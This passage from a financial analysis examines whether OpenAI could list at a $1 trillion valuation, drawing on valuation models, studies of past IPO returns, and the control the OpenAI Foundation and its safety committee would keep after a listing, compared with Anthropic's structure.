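His model values Anthropic at about $1.48 for each dollar of 2036 revenue. At that ratio, OpenAI would need about $675 billion of revenue in 2036 to be worth $1 trillion. His August slides, *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (2026), point to a similar figure by working backwards from a price to the revenue it requires. In the slides, a $2 trillion company with an after-tax margin of 30% and a 10% cost of capital needs about $1.2 trillion of revenue if the AI market takes ten years to mature, and nearly $2 trillion if it takes fifteen. A $1 trillion valuation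 requires half as much revenue, so OpenAI would need about $600 billion in ten years.

That is 33% growth a year for a decade, starting from $35 billion. If OpenAI reached $350 billion in 2030, it would need to grow only about 9% a year over the following six years, compared with 27% a year if it reached $140 billion.

Damodaran has not endorsed the price, though. In an interview that 财联社 reported on 3 December 2026, he said that OpenAI would find it very difficult to list at $1 trillion. He called Anthropic's valuation absurd and predicted that it would fall unless the cost of training and running its models improved. He could still have thought Anthropic worth $1.5 trillion, as he estimated in October, because its share price had meanwhile risen to about a third above the offer price, giving it a fully diluted valuation of almost $2 trillion.

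The technology investor Gene Munster argued before the March 2026 round that OpenAI was "still undervalued" at $830 billion and could double or triple in value over the next few years, according to Webull. At 25 times earnings, doubling would require a yearly profit of about $66 billion, close to the first row of the table above, and tripling would require about $100 billion. For his forecast to hold, OpenAI would have to come near its revenue target and keep a quarter of that revenue as profit, or investors would have to pay more than 25 times earnings.

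Mawson reports that the research firm Zacks valued OpenAI at around $1 trillion in June. This estimate adds little support for a $1 trillion valuation, because Zacks relied on analysts' comments, and by then the press had been repeating the figure for eight months.

Ludovic Phalippou, a finance professor at Oxford, rejects valuing such companies by forecasting their cash flows. In *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* (2026), he accepts that the calculations can be flawless but argues that "the inputs usually matter far more than the mathematics". He writes that a forecaster can perhaps predict the cash flows of an electricity utility, but not those of a company whose main product hardly existed a few years ago. He offers his own valuation of under $1 billion without using a cash flow model.

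Phalippou is right about precision. Damodaran's highest revenue figure is more than seven times his lowest, and $1.48 trillion is not a precise figure. But an investor deciding whether to buy at $1 trillion has to make assumptions, and leaving them unwritten doesn't improve them. Working backwards from the price avoids most of Phalippou's objection, because it shows what would have to happen to justify the price without predicting that it will.

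### The bubble argument

Some critics think the whole AI sector is overpriced. In the same December interview, Damodaran estimated that AI products bring in between $250 billion and $300 billion in total revenue, while companies have put $4 trillion to $5 trillion into data centers and other AI infrastructure. He said that either the revenue grows into the trillions or owners will have to write off a large part of that investment.

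His August slides apply the same reasoning to share prices. They take $5 trillion as a conservative total value for all the companies that sell AI products and services. With a 10-year wait and a 20% margin, those companies together would need about $5 trillion in yearly revenue to justify that value.

This argument is stronger against the sector than against OpenAI. Even if investors are wrong about AI companies as a group, they can be right about one that takes enough of the market. OpenAI would need $600 billion of the $5 trillion, or 12%. Overbuilding might even help OpenAI, since owners of half-empty data centers would have to rent out computing power more cheaply, but only on capacity it hadn't already agreed to buy at higher prices.

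AI could also succeed while OpenAI's shareholders do badly. In *The AI Trade Deconstructed* (2026), written after the sell-off of early November, Damodaran argues that the interests of chip suppliers, data center builders and model developers are starting to diverge, and that investors are becoming less willing to raise or lower the prices of all three together. 鲍 reports that OpenAI has sharply cut its prices for business customers to compete with Anthropic and with cheap models that anyone can download. Lower prices can spread the use of AI while leaving less profit for the companies that develop it.

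### Can OpenAI keep a fifth of its revenue?

OpenAI's revenue supports a $1 trillion valuation fairly well. The company is ahead of the pace required by the 2025 forecast that Battelle dismissed as fantasy, and its annualized revenue rose by about a quarter between July and September, to about $50 billion. At $1 trillion, OpenAI would be valued at a third less than Anthropic's offer valuation, although it has more consumers. If OpenAI meets its September target, it needs a margin of only 21% in 2030, and profitable software companies often earn more than that.

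Critics can accept much of this and still think OpenAI is worth less than $1 trillion. HSBC, for instance, projected a large funding gap even after allowing for $213 billion of revenue in 2030. OpenAI lost about $1.35 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, including stock compensation. It has to keep training new models to hold its customers, and to cut prices because rivals do. On this view, OpenAI could earn very little even with $350 billion of revenue.

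Optimists and pessimists therefore disagree about the profit margin OpenAI can keep after paying for computing, including training its next models. Optimists treat training mainly as an investment in growth and expect spending on it to shrink relative to revenue as the company gets bigger, while pessimists treat it as a permanent cost of staying in business, like a retailer's rent.

Anthropic's results are the best evidence for the optimists. According to Damodaran, its computing costs fell from more than 250% of quarterly revenue to 48% while it was still developing frontier models. So revenue can grow faster than computing costs, at least for a while. But even with costs that low, Anthropic's operating margin was only about 9% in its best quarter, and it made a small loss in the next. No frontier AI developer has yet reported a full-year margin close to the 21% that OpenAI would need.

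## What studies of earlier IPOs show

A valuation model depends on guesses about one company's future. Studies of earlier IPOs can avoid most of those guesses because they use records of what happened to thousands of companies and the people who bought their shares. But nearly all of those companies were tiny compared with OpenAI. The median US company that listed between 1980 and 2025 was worth $339 million after its first day of trading, in 2025 dollars, according to *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2026), a collection of statistics by a finance professor at the University of Florida. At $1 trillion, OpenAI would be worth almost 3,000 times as much.

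### Why companies go public

*Why Do Companies Go Public?* (Pagano, Panetta and Zingales, 1998) compared Italian companies before and after their IPOs with companies that stayed private. It covered 69 listings, according to *Why European firms go public?*, a later survey of finance chiefs. Companies were more likely to list if they were large or in an industry with a high market-to-book ratio, where investors pay a lot for a company relative to the assets in its accounts. The newly listed companies had already grown and invested heavily, and they seemed to use the IPO to put their finances back in order rather than to fund future growth. They could borrow more cheaply after listing.

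OpenAI does not fit the main finding well, because it has yet to do most of its planned spending. The finding about credit probably does apply to it. Lenders to a listed company of any size can read its audited accounts and watch its share price, and OpenAI currently pays a lot to borrow.

Asking executives directly gives a different answer. Brau and Fawcett (2006), in *Initial Public Offerings*, surveyed 336 chief financial officers. Some worked at companies that had gone public, and others at companies that had withdrawn an IPO or never tried one, according to BYU Marriott's *BYU Study Clarifies Misunderstood Motivations Behind IPOs*. Their main reason for listing was to make acquisitions easier. (Yahoo's purchase of Broadcast.com in 1999, for a reported $5.7 billion in Yahoo shares, is an extreme example.)

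But *Initial Public Offerings* (Brau, Ryan and DeGraw, 2006), published the same year, surveyed 438 finance chiefs and found that they mainly wanted money for growth and a way for owners to sell shares. Brau worked on both surveys, so the ranking of motives evidently depends a lot on who answers and how the question is asked.

The finance chiefs Brau and Fawcett surveyed said they timed an IPO by the state of the whole stock market, and that the main reason to stay private was to keep control over decisions. Neither consideration depends much on a company's size, and both match what OpenAI and its advisers have said. The advisers pointed to volatile technology stocks in June, and OpenAI wrote that some things it wanted to do were likely easier as a private company.

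### What buyers earned

Ritter measures the first-day gain, from the offer price to the first closing price, and the three-year return for someone who bought at that close. He compares the three-year return with that of the whole US stock market over the same period.

| US IPOs | Number | Average first-day gain | Average return over the next three years | Compared with the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
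| All, 1980–2024 | 9,253 | 18.9% | 19.1% | 20.5 points worse |
| Yearly sales under $100 million | 5,168 | 23.3% | 5.8% | 33.7 points worse |
| Yearly sales of $1 billion or more | 835 | 9.6% | 32.2% | 1.8 points worse |
| Unprofitable, sales over $100 million | 1,011 | 18.5% | 26.6% | 2.3 points worse |
| Unprofitable technology companies, sales over $100 million, without 1999 and 2000 | 417 | 23.7% | 41.2% | 11.1 points better |

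(All rows but the first cover 1980 to 2023.)

The well-known poor performance of IPOs is mostly limited to small companies. Companies with at least $1 billion in sales roughly kept pace with the market, and OpenAI expects sales of $35 billion this year.

The averages are also higher than the typical IPO's return. Fortune (2026) reports that the median IPO was down about 26% three years after its first close. The mean is positive because a few companies rose enormously. Yahoo, the most extreme case, gained 3,590% in the three years after its first day. Someone who buys only OpenAI, rather than shares in every IPO, should expect a return closer to the median for companies like it than to the mean, with a small chance of a very large gain.

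OpenAI most resembles the companies in the last row, which did well, but that row leaves out the dot-com bubble of 1999 and 2000. Ritter's figures for all years include 93 more unprofitable companies with over $100 million in sales, technology and otherwise, than his figures without the bubble. The averages imply that those 93 companies lost about 36% over three years, about 13 points worse than the market, which also fell. So the record of the 417 is reassuring only to a buyer who already believes that AI shares are not in a similar bubble.

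### The price paid for each dollar of sales

A high valuation relative to sales is the clearest warning sign in this research. In an interview with Charles Schwab, Ritter said that companies valued at more than 10 times sales when they went public have done worse on average than those with lower multiples, and that those above 40 times have generally been disappointing.

Two estimates based on Ritter's data differ widely on how far the most expensive IPOs fell short of the market. Carson Group's *The Summer of Mega-IPOs* looks at companies with at least $100 million in sales and finds that those valued above 40 times sales lost 44.8% in the three years after their first close, 58.5 percentage points worse than the market. Currency's *Mind the expectation gap* (2026) puts the shortfall at 15.4% and says that only 14 of 4,110 large IPOs were that expensive.

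Carson and Currency probably calculate the multiple from different prices. A company that sells its shares at 25 times sales and doubles on its first day closes at 50 times sales, so it is above 40 only by its closing price. Carson's expensive companies gained an average of 93.6% on their first day, against 35.4% for Currency's 14, so Carson's group must include many that became expensive only once trading began. Their later losses partly reversed that first-day gain.

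At $1 trillion, OpenAI would list at about 29 times its expected 2026 sales. When Reuters first reported the figure in October 2025, it was about 76 times that year's sales, well within the range where buyers have done worst. The increase in sales makes the same valuation look much less risky. But a first-day gain of 40% would put OpenAI back above 40 times sales, and even 29 is well above the level at which Ritter finds that returns weaken. The sample of 14 companies is also far too small to show that 40 is a meaningful threshold.

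The first-day gain also matters to OpenAI's existing owners. Ritter calls it "money left on the table" because the company could in principle have sold the shares at the higher price. According to Currency, companies that sold 10% or less of their shares gained an average of 32.4% on the first day, compared with 7.6% for those that sold more than 40%. OpenAI would sell about 6%. But SpaceX and Anthropic sold similar fractions this year and gained only 19% and 17%, about the historical average for all IPOs. Companies this large may therefore not see the bigger gains that usually follow such small sales.

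If OpenAI sold $60 billion of shares and they rose 18% on the first day, it would leave about $11 billion on the table, meaning the shares would close that much above what investors paid for them. All 90 US IPOs of 2025 together left $13.1 billion, according to Carson Group. Listing at $1 trillion instead of the March valuation of $852 billion would save OpenAI's existing owners about $10 billion, slightly less than the $11 billion left on the table. The first-day gain could therefore cost them as much as the concession that Altman reportedly refused to make.

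Buyers who get shares at the offer price have done much better. Including the first day's return, the average IPO returned 36.3% over three years, only 3.3 points less than the market. People who buy on the exchange bear most of the shortfall, so small investors would benefit materially if OpenAI reserved shares for them in the IPO, as Friar has suggested.

### The largest listings

Because SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to list, several writers in 2026 looked at how very large IPOs had performed, with conflicting results. Traders Union's *SpaceX IPO outlook highlights risk of underperforming the U.S. market* reports that Reuters examined the 50 highest-valued IPOs of the past five years and found that three quarters had done worse than the S&P 500. Their average return was 27%, against 53% for the index. Index.vn cites data on the ten largest US IPOs by initial valuation, whose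 shares fell by a median of 26% in their first year. Yet Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported in April that the top 1% of each year's IPOs by amount raised had beaten the market by an average of about 60% over five years.

These findings can all be true. More than half of the US IPOs from 2021 to 2025 took place in 2021, a boom year, so Reuters' sample probably includes many companies that listed near a peak. The top 1% is only one or two companies in a typical recent year, and a few big winners can raise the average of such a small group. Returns may also be poor in the first year after listing and good in the next four.

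Facebook and Alibaba followed that last pattern. Before this year, only Saudi Aramco had listed at a valuation above $1 trillion. The percentages below are measured from the first closing price and exclude dividends.

| | Facebook | Alibaba | Saudi Aramco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing | May 2012, New York | September 2014, New York | December 2019, Riyadh |
| Valuation at the offer price | $104 billion | $169 billion | $1.7 trillion |
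| Offer price | $38 | $68 | 32 riyals |
| First close | $38.23 | $93.89 | 35.2 riyals |
| One year later | About $26 (down 31%) | About $66 (down 30%) | About 35 riyals (level) |
| Three years later | About $81 (up 112%) | About $179 (up about 90%) | About 34 riyals, adjusted for bonus shares (down slightly) |

Over the same three-year periods, the S&P 500 rose by about 64% for Facebook and 25% for Alibaba, so both stocks beat it easily. But anyone who had waited a year could have bought either stock for about 30% less. In October 2022, eight years after its IPO, Alibaba traded below its offer price again.

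Facebook and Alibaba were both profitable when they listed, which makes them an imperfect guide to a company that lost more than it earned in revenue last quarter. Aramco is closer to OpenAI in size, but it was enormously profitable, the Saudi state kept more than 98% of it, and most of the buyers were Saudi. It is still a useful precedent for holding out for a round number. Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2016 that Aramco was worth over $2 trillion, and the government postponed an IPO planned for 2018. When Aramco finally listed, the offer price valued it at 15% less than his figure. Its market value briefly reached $2 trillion on the second day of trading.

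Very large companies also have less room to grow. Facebook's first public buyers could make ten times their money if the company reached about $1 trillion, whereas people who buy OpenAI at a $1 trillion valuation would need it to reach $10 trillion. Advisor Perspectives (2026) argued in June that by listing so late, SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic let private investors capture much of the growth that public shareholders used to share. This is a good argument against expecting returns like Facebook's but a weaker one against buying, because shareholders who pay a fair price can earn a normal return without tenfold growth.

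None of these comparisons covers an IPO large enough to move the market. The typical company in Ritter's data could sell shares, as could its insiders when the lock-up ended, without affecting other companies' prices. OpenAI would list with more than $900 billion of its shares still to be released, and SpaceX and Anthropic would also have shares to release. Averages from small companies probably understate the resulting pressure on the share price.

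### Why listings come in waves

Companies go public in clusters. Ritter counts 476 US IPOs in 1999, 380 in 2000 and 80 in 2001. There were 311 in 2021 and 38 in 2022. Busy periods, which researchers call hot markets, are generally also periods of high prices. The median technology company that listed in 2000 ended its first day of trading valued at 49.5 times sales, compared with 13.4 times for those that listed in 2001.

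Investors who bought IPOs in hot markets have often done badly. Shares of companies that listed in 1999 lost 48% over three years, according to Fortune (2026), which also cites Ritter's finding that IPOs from unusually busy years tend to disappoint.

Economists disagree about why IPOs cluster. Some think executives notice that investors are overpaying and sell them shares before prices fall. Others think a promising new technology raises share prices and also gives companies good reasons to invest, so many need money at the same time, even if investors aren't overpaying. Either explanation would produce the same wave of IPOs, and high prices alone can't show which is right, because they could reflect real prospects as easily as investors' mistakes.

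Swedroe's *Gaming the IPO Window* describes a study that tried to separate the two. The researchers identified sectors that looked overpriced using patterns that have predicted returns in the past, such as momentum (stocks that have risen recently tend to keep rising for a while) and profitability, instead of high prices. Companies that listed when their sector looked most overpriced did 20% worse than expected over five years.

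This supports the opportunist view, since companies raising money for sound investments should not lag so consistently. Pagano and colleagues add some support, because the Italian companies they studied listed when industry valuations were high but did not seem to be paying for new investment. However, the patterns that predict returns may partly reflect risk rather than investors' mistakes, in which case low returns don't prove that the shares were overpriced. Poor returns also don't show what executives believed, and the executives may have been as overoptimistic as the buyers.

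The case that frontier AI developers need money to invest is much stronger than it was for the Italian companies. OpenAI, for one, has little prospect of paying for its planned computing from its own profits. But a company that needs money can also prefer to raise it when investors will pay high prices for its shares, so large computing costs do not rule out opportunism.

It is also unclear whether this is a hot market in the usual sense. Only 90 companies went public in 2025, a quiet year, but the amount raised in 2026 is extraordinary. Before SpaceX listed, Carson Group pointed out that the $75 billion SpaceX planned to raise was more than all the IPOs of 1999 had raised. That is not true after adjusting for inflation, since the 1999 total is about $125 billion in 2025 dollars. SpaceX and Anthropic together, however, have raised almost $180 billion, though the whole stock market is also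 much larger than it was in 1999. Three-year returns for the AI developers that listed this year won't be available until 2029, so nobody can yet test directly whether they sold shares at the market's peak.

Novel Investor's *The Hype and Hot Air Around IPOs* reports that the number of IPOs drops by about half after a month in which the market falls by 5% or more. OpenAI's decision to postpone its listing when technology shares turned volatile fits this pattern. The delay is therefore weaker evidence that something was unusually wrong with the business, and it is easier to believe that the decision was mainly about price.

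### What happens to research after an IPO

Going public may change how a company does research, but a simple comparison of its research before and after the IPO cannot show whether the IPO caused any change. A company might go public just after its best invention, and its later work would then look worse even if the IPO had no effect. Comparing public companies with private ones has a similar problem, because the two groups probably differed to begin with.

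Bernstein (2011), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, addressed this problem by studying only companies that had filed for an IPO, some of which completed it while others withdrew. These two groups could still differ, since a company with weak prospects might be more likely to withdraw. So he used movements in the Nasdaq in the weeks after filing, while the banks were collecting orders. Whether the market rises or falls in those weeks is close to random. A fall leads more companies to withdraw, but a brief one should have little effect on the quality of a company's research years later.

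Suppose 100 companies file to go public just before the market rises and 90 of them list, while another 100 file just before it falls and only 70 list. Suppose also that a company's patents later receive 10 citations each if it stays private and 6 if it lists.

- Average after a rising market: (90 × 6 + 10 × 10) ÷ 100 = 6.4 citations
- Average after a falling market: (70 × 6 + 30 × 10) ÷ 100 = 7.2 citations
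- Difference in citations: 6.4 − 7.2 = −0.8
- Difference in the share that listed: 90% − 70% = 20%
- Effect of listing: −0.8 ÷ 0.20 = −4 citations

The calculation recovers the true effect of listing, a loss of four citations per patent, without comparing companies that chose to list with those that chose not to. Economists call the market movement an instrument.

Bernstein estimated in a working paper that the novelty of companies' innovation fell by 50% after they went public. A later account by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2013) reported that patent quality, measured by citations, fell by about 40% over the five years after an IPO. The published version of the paper, *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015), attributes part of the decline to skilled inventors leaving after the IPO and those who stayed becoming less productive. But the listed companies also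 hired new people and bought innovations from outside.

The method works only if the market's movement affects later research solely through the IPO. This is reasonable to assume for an ordinary dip, but almost a third of the IPOs withdrawn between 1985 and 2003 were withdrawn in 2000, when the dot-com bubble burst. A crash can hurt research in many ways. For example, companies that had just listed may have lost inventors because their shares collapsed, and a company that lists in calmer times might not suffer the same loss.

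The finding about departures probably applies to OpenAI, though less strongly than to the companies Bernstein studied. Many employees at those companies could not easily sell shares before the IPO, so listing made them rich and free to leave at about the same time. OpenAI's staff sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025 alone, so some of them already have that freedom. But most of their remaining shares would become much easier to sell after an IPO, and rival developers would be eager to hire OpenAI's employees.

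The finding about patents applies poorly to OpenAI. Frontier AI developers keep many of their most valuable methods secret, so patent citations could fall without any change in the quality of their models. OpenAI also has an unusually strong commercial reason to keep up its research. Its customers can switch to a better model within weeks, whereas a company with one successful device can neglect research for years before its revenue suffers.

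Bernstein's estimate applies to companies whose decision to list depended on the state of the market. OpenAI resembles them in that respect, since it reportedly put off its own IPO when technology shares fell. But his comparison requires hundreds of companies, some that list and some that withdraw, and there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so nobody will be able to repeat it for them.

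## Who would control a listed OpenAI

People who buy shares in an IPO can normally vote for the company's directors. Under OpenAI's present rules, buyers would have no such vote because the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director. The foundation could keep that power even if it sold all its ordinary shares. How long this arrangement would last after a listing depends on OpenAI's charter and on promises made to two state attorneys general.

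### How the 2025 restructuring divided OpenAI

From 2019 to 2025, the nonprofit ran OpenAI's business through a limited liability company, and a cap limited what investors could earn. The nonprofit reportedly owned only about 2% of that company but had a right to all profits above the cap, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). (Not For Private Gain is a campaign by critics of the restructuring, among them a former OpenAI employee.)

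In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control and leave it to run charitable programs. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, pressed for a different plan, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). On 28 October 2025 the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The restructuring removed the profit cap and gave every owner conventional shares, which are much easier to sell to the public.

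The October 2025 stakes in the table below come from OpenAI's *Our structure*. New share sales have since diluted the Foundation and Microsoft. Not For Private Gain (2026) calculates that the March round cut the Foundation's stake to 22.3%. The same method gives the other later figures:

| Owner | October 2025 | After the March 2026 round | If the autumn round reaches $20 billion | After a $60 billion IPO at $1 trillion |
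|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | 22.3% | 21.9% | 20.7% |
| Microsoft | 27% | 23.1% | 22.8% | 21.5% |
| Everyone else | 47% | 54.6% | 55.3% | 57.8% |

These estimates assume that investors bought only new shares and that neither the Foundation nor Microsoft bought or sold any. They also exclude new shares issued to staff, so the true stakes are probably a little lower.

The Foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That made the Foundation the largest US charity, according to a *New York Times* report relayed in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). About $140.2 billion of the total was equity, and $26.8 billion was rights to more shares. At a $1 trillion listing, the equity alone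 would be worth about $219 billion.

The rights include a warrant, which lets the Foundation acquire more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The further the price exceeds that level, the more shares the Foundation gets. The March price of $687.69 and the gain since October imply a starting price of about $470 and a threshold of about $4,700. To reach that from an IPO price of about $800, the shares would have to rise almost sixfold by October 2040, or 14% a year. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could give the Foundation a reason to favor speed when caution would be better for the public.

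In July, The American Bazaar's *OpenAI discusses 5% government stake ahead of planned IPO* (2026) reported talks about giving the US government a 5% stake in OpenAI. Not For Private Gain noted in September that OpenAI had not said whether these would be new shares or come from an existing owner. Issuing new shares would reduce the Foundation's stake by about one percentage point. If the Foundation had to supply the whole 5%, it would give up almost a quarter of its holding, or $50 billion in shares at a $1 trillion valuation.

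### How the Foundation controls the company

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through a special class of stock, Class N, which is separate from its ordinary shares. Under the Foundation's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), this stock gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint directors of OpenAI Group, as well as the power to remove them. Those directors hire and fire the chief executive. Microsoft owns slightly more of the company than the Foundation does but cannot appoint directors.

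OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines;
- change its stated mission;
- sell the company or its material assets;
- issue more Class N stock;
- create most kinds of new shares that carry a vote on electing directors;
- change its charter or bylaws in ways that hurt the Class N holder more than other shareholders.

Dilution reduces the Foundation's share of OpenAI's value but not its control. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, object that the Foundation could sell its entire stake and still choose the board. This is a fair warning to investors, who may assume that whoever controls a company also shares in its losses. But a Foundation without shares would have less reason to put profit ahead of its mission.

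Other shareholders' one way to act against directors is to remove them by a two-thirds vote, and they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain's account of the charter. If every ordinary share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal after the IPO, its supporters would need 84% of all the other votes. If Microsoft also opposed the removal, it would fail, because everyone else would own only 57.8% of the shares. Even if a removal succeeded, the Foundation would choose the replacements.

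The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. He can attend the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

Under OpenAI's safety framework, an internal group assesses a model, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. The committee does not normally make this first decision.

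Founders usually use special voting shares to keep control. In February 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was considering special voting powers for its nonprofit, partly to fend off a takeover by Elon Musk. The Class N stock serves much the same purpose. Not For Private Gain points out that it also protects the current directors, because nearly all of them sit on both boards. OpenAI would need the Foundation's written approval to give Altman or anyone else new shares with extra votes on electing directors.

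### Which terms would survive a listing

Investors in private companies often have special rights that end at an IPO. The California agreement has no clause that ends it at an IPO, and it can end only if both sides consent in writing. But companies usually adopt a new charter when they list, so OpenAI will probably rewrite some of the charter provisions that these powers depend on.

| Term | After a listing | Who could change it |
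|---|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints and can remove directors | Continues while it holds Class N stock | The Foundation's board could give up the stock |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Continues as part of the charter | OpenAI Group, with the Foundation's approval |
| The safety committee can halt a release | Continues under the California agreement | California's attorney general would have to agree to drop it |
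| The committee has an approval right under a contract | Unclear, because the contract is private | The Foundation and OpenAI Group |
| Most of the company's directors are independent | Continues under the California agreement | California's attorney general would have to agree to drop it |

The main weakness is that the Foundation can give up its own control, a decision the California agreement expressly leaves to the Foundation's board. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or to a charter amendment that removes its sole right to appoint directors. This gives the attorney general time to investigate, but no automatic veto. To stop the change, the attorney general would probably have to persuade a court that the directors were breaking the agreement or their duties to the charity.

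The safety committee's contractual right is harder to judge. OpenAI must send California any material amendment "promptly", which may mean after signing it. But the Foundation must announce material changes to the committee's authority in advance. In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that both the Class N powers and the committee's rights would survive an IPO. OpenAI's public S-1 should help settle this, since it must include the company's charter and most important contracts.

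The Foundation may have to approve the IPO itself. It has the right to approve new shares that carry a vote on electing directors, except Class B shares issued in acquisitions. That exception suggests that Class B shares carry some vote of this kind, and it would not seem to cover Class B shares sold to the public for cash. OpenAI could avoid the question by selling shares without that vote.

(Ordinary shareholders probably do not need to approve more stock for an IPO. OpenAI's charter authorizes 17.87 billion common shares, according to *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, while the March price implies that only about 1.24 billion shares of all kinds exist.)

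### What directors would owe the new shareholders

In an ordinary Delaware company, directors work for the long-term benefit of the shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the company's stated public benefit. In a May 2025 letter, Not For Private Gain objected that this default would not put OpenAI's mission first.

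Under OpenAI's charter, directors may now consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, when they decide on safety and security. If they thought a new model was too dangerous, they could not legally release it for the sake of earning $5 billion. On other matters, such as the price of a ChatGPT subscription, they can weigh profit in the usual way.

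The boundary between the two kinds of decision is important, but OpenAI has not published one. Aguilar and Bracy complain that the charter does not define "safety and security decisions". A contract to supply an army, for example, could fall on either side. Not For Private Gain criticizes the stricter duty for not explicitly covering lobbying, where profit and the mission could also conflict.

A listing would make it much easier for shareholders to sue over how directors balance competing interests. Under Delaware law, shareholders who bring such a suit must together own at least 2% of the company, which would be $20 billion of shares at a $1 trillion valuation. If the company is listed, they need either 2% or $2 million of shares, whichever is less. A wealthy individual could therefore meet the requirement alone after an IPO, while only a few very large owners could do so today.

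In such suits, some shareholders might argue that directors neglected the mission, and others that they neglected profit. Both would find it hard to win, because the law protects a decision if directors are informed, have no personal interest in it and reach a result that a person of sound judgment could approve. Delaware has had public benefit corporations only since 2013, and its courts have hardly tested the balancing duty. A complaint about lost profit would be especially weak if it concerned a safety decision, because OpenAI's charter forbids directors to consider shareholders' financial interests in those decisions.

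Members of the public cannot enforce the balance, though the mission is meant to benefit them. They depend on the attorneys general, who can act if the Foundation's directors violate its charitable purpose. In Delaware, the attorney general legally represents a charity's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity".

Aguilar and Bracy belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 organizations that wants the SEC to pause the IPO or attach conditions until OpenAI fully discloses these risks. The SEC could require OpenAI to explain clearly who controls it, but not to change its structure. The coalition also reports that California's attorney general has confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI. If the investigation is still open when OpenAI lists, investors will want to know whether it could lead the company to change its structure.

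### How Anthropic's founders and trust share control

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it divides control differently. Anthropic's S-1 describes five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One per share | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% of votes on general matters | No |
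| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

(Class N means opposite things at the two companies. At OpenAI it carries control, and at Anthropic it carries almost no votes.)

Anthropic's trust has five seats and can choose four of the company's seven directors. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company. They include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The trust does not manage the company day to day (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

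Anthropic's founders hold a single Class F share that normally lets them choose who gets the other three board seats. Each founder has about 240 million Class A shares, so together they own roughly 9% of the company on a fully diluted basis. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with less than 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the general vote. Selling more stock to the public does not dilute this power. If most of the founders cannot agree, the Class F share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of the Class A shareholders. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

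OpenAI's text is stricter on safety, because Anthropic's directors must balance its public benefit against shareholders' interests. But Anthropic's trustees have no shares to protect, while OpenAI's Foundation has a holding worth more than $200 billion at the IPO price OpenAI wants. Neither body's control is guaranteed. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's S-1 as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, and OpenAI's Foundation can give up its control.

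Anthropic's IPO is also the best evidence of how investors would react to OpenAI's structure. Before the offering, Axios suggested that some investors might pay less for shares in a public benefit corporation. Anthropic warned buyers that they would generally be unable to affect any shareholder vote, yet still sold its shares above the planned price range. Lichtenberg cites Ritter's finding that shares of technology companies with more than one class of stock have outperformed comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over three years. Weak voting rights may not be the reason, since popular companies can more easily persuade investors to accept them. But the finding makes it unlikely that OpenAI's control structure alone would keep it from a $1 trillion valuation.

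The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic's founders built the business and still own shares in it, while OpenAI's investors would have to trust a charity whose directors owe their loyalty to its mission. Some investors may want a lower share price to compensate.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk co-founded OpenAI and donated to it in its early years. In 2024 he sued the company and Altman, arguing that they had betrayed the charitable purpose of his donations by turning OpenAI into a profit-making business. Musk also had a commercial interest in the outcome, because his own AI company competes with OpenAI. The case was at trial in a California federal court in May 2026.

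The suit threatened an IPO more than an ordinary claim for damages would have, because it challenged OpenAI's restructuring. If a court had ordered OpenAI to reverse it, investors could not have been sure what their shares entitled them to. OpenAI could have disclosed that risk in its prospectus, but banks would still have found the shares very hard to price.

The restructuring remained in place after the trial. OpenAI submitted its draft S-1 less than four weeks after Kolter testified on 12 May. In September, Not For Private Gain found that the Foundation still held its Class N stock and that OpenAI had not amended its charter since the restructuring. The trial also produced sworn testimony about how the Foundation had been using its powers.

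### Would the Foundation use its powers?

OpenAI's board has used its strongest power once, when it fired Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal right to dismiss him but could not make the staff stay. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and he returned four days later. An independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, as Stokel-Walker recounts.

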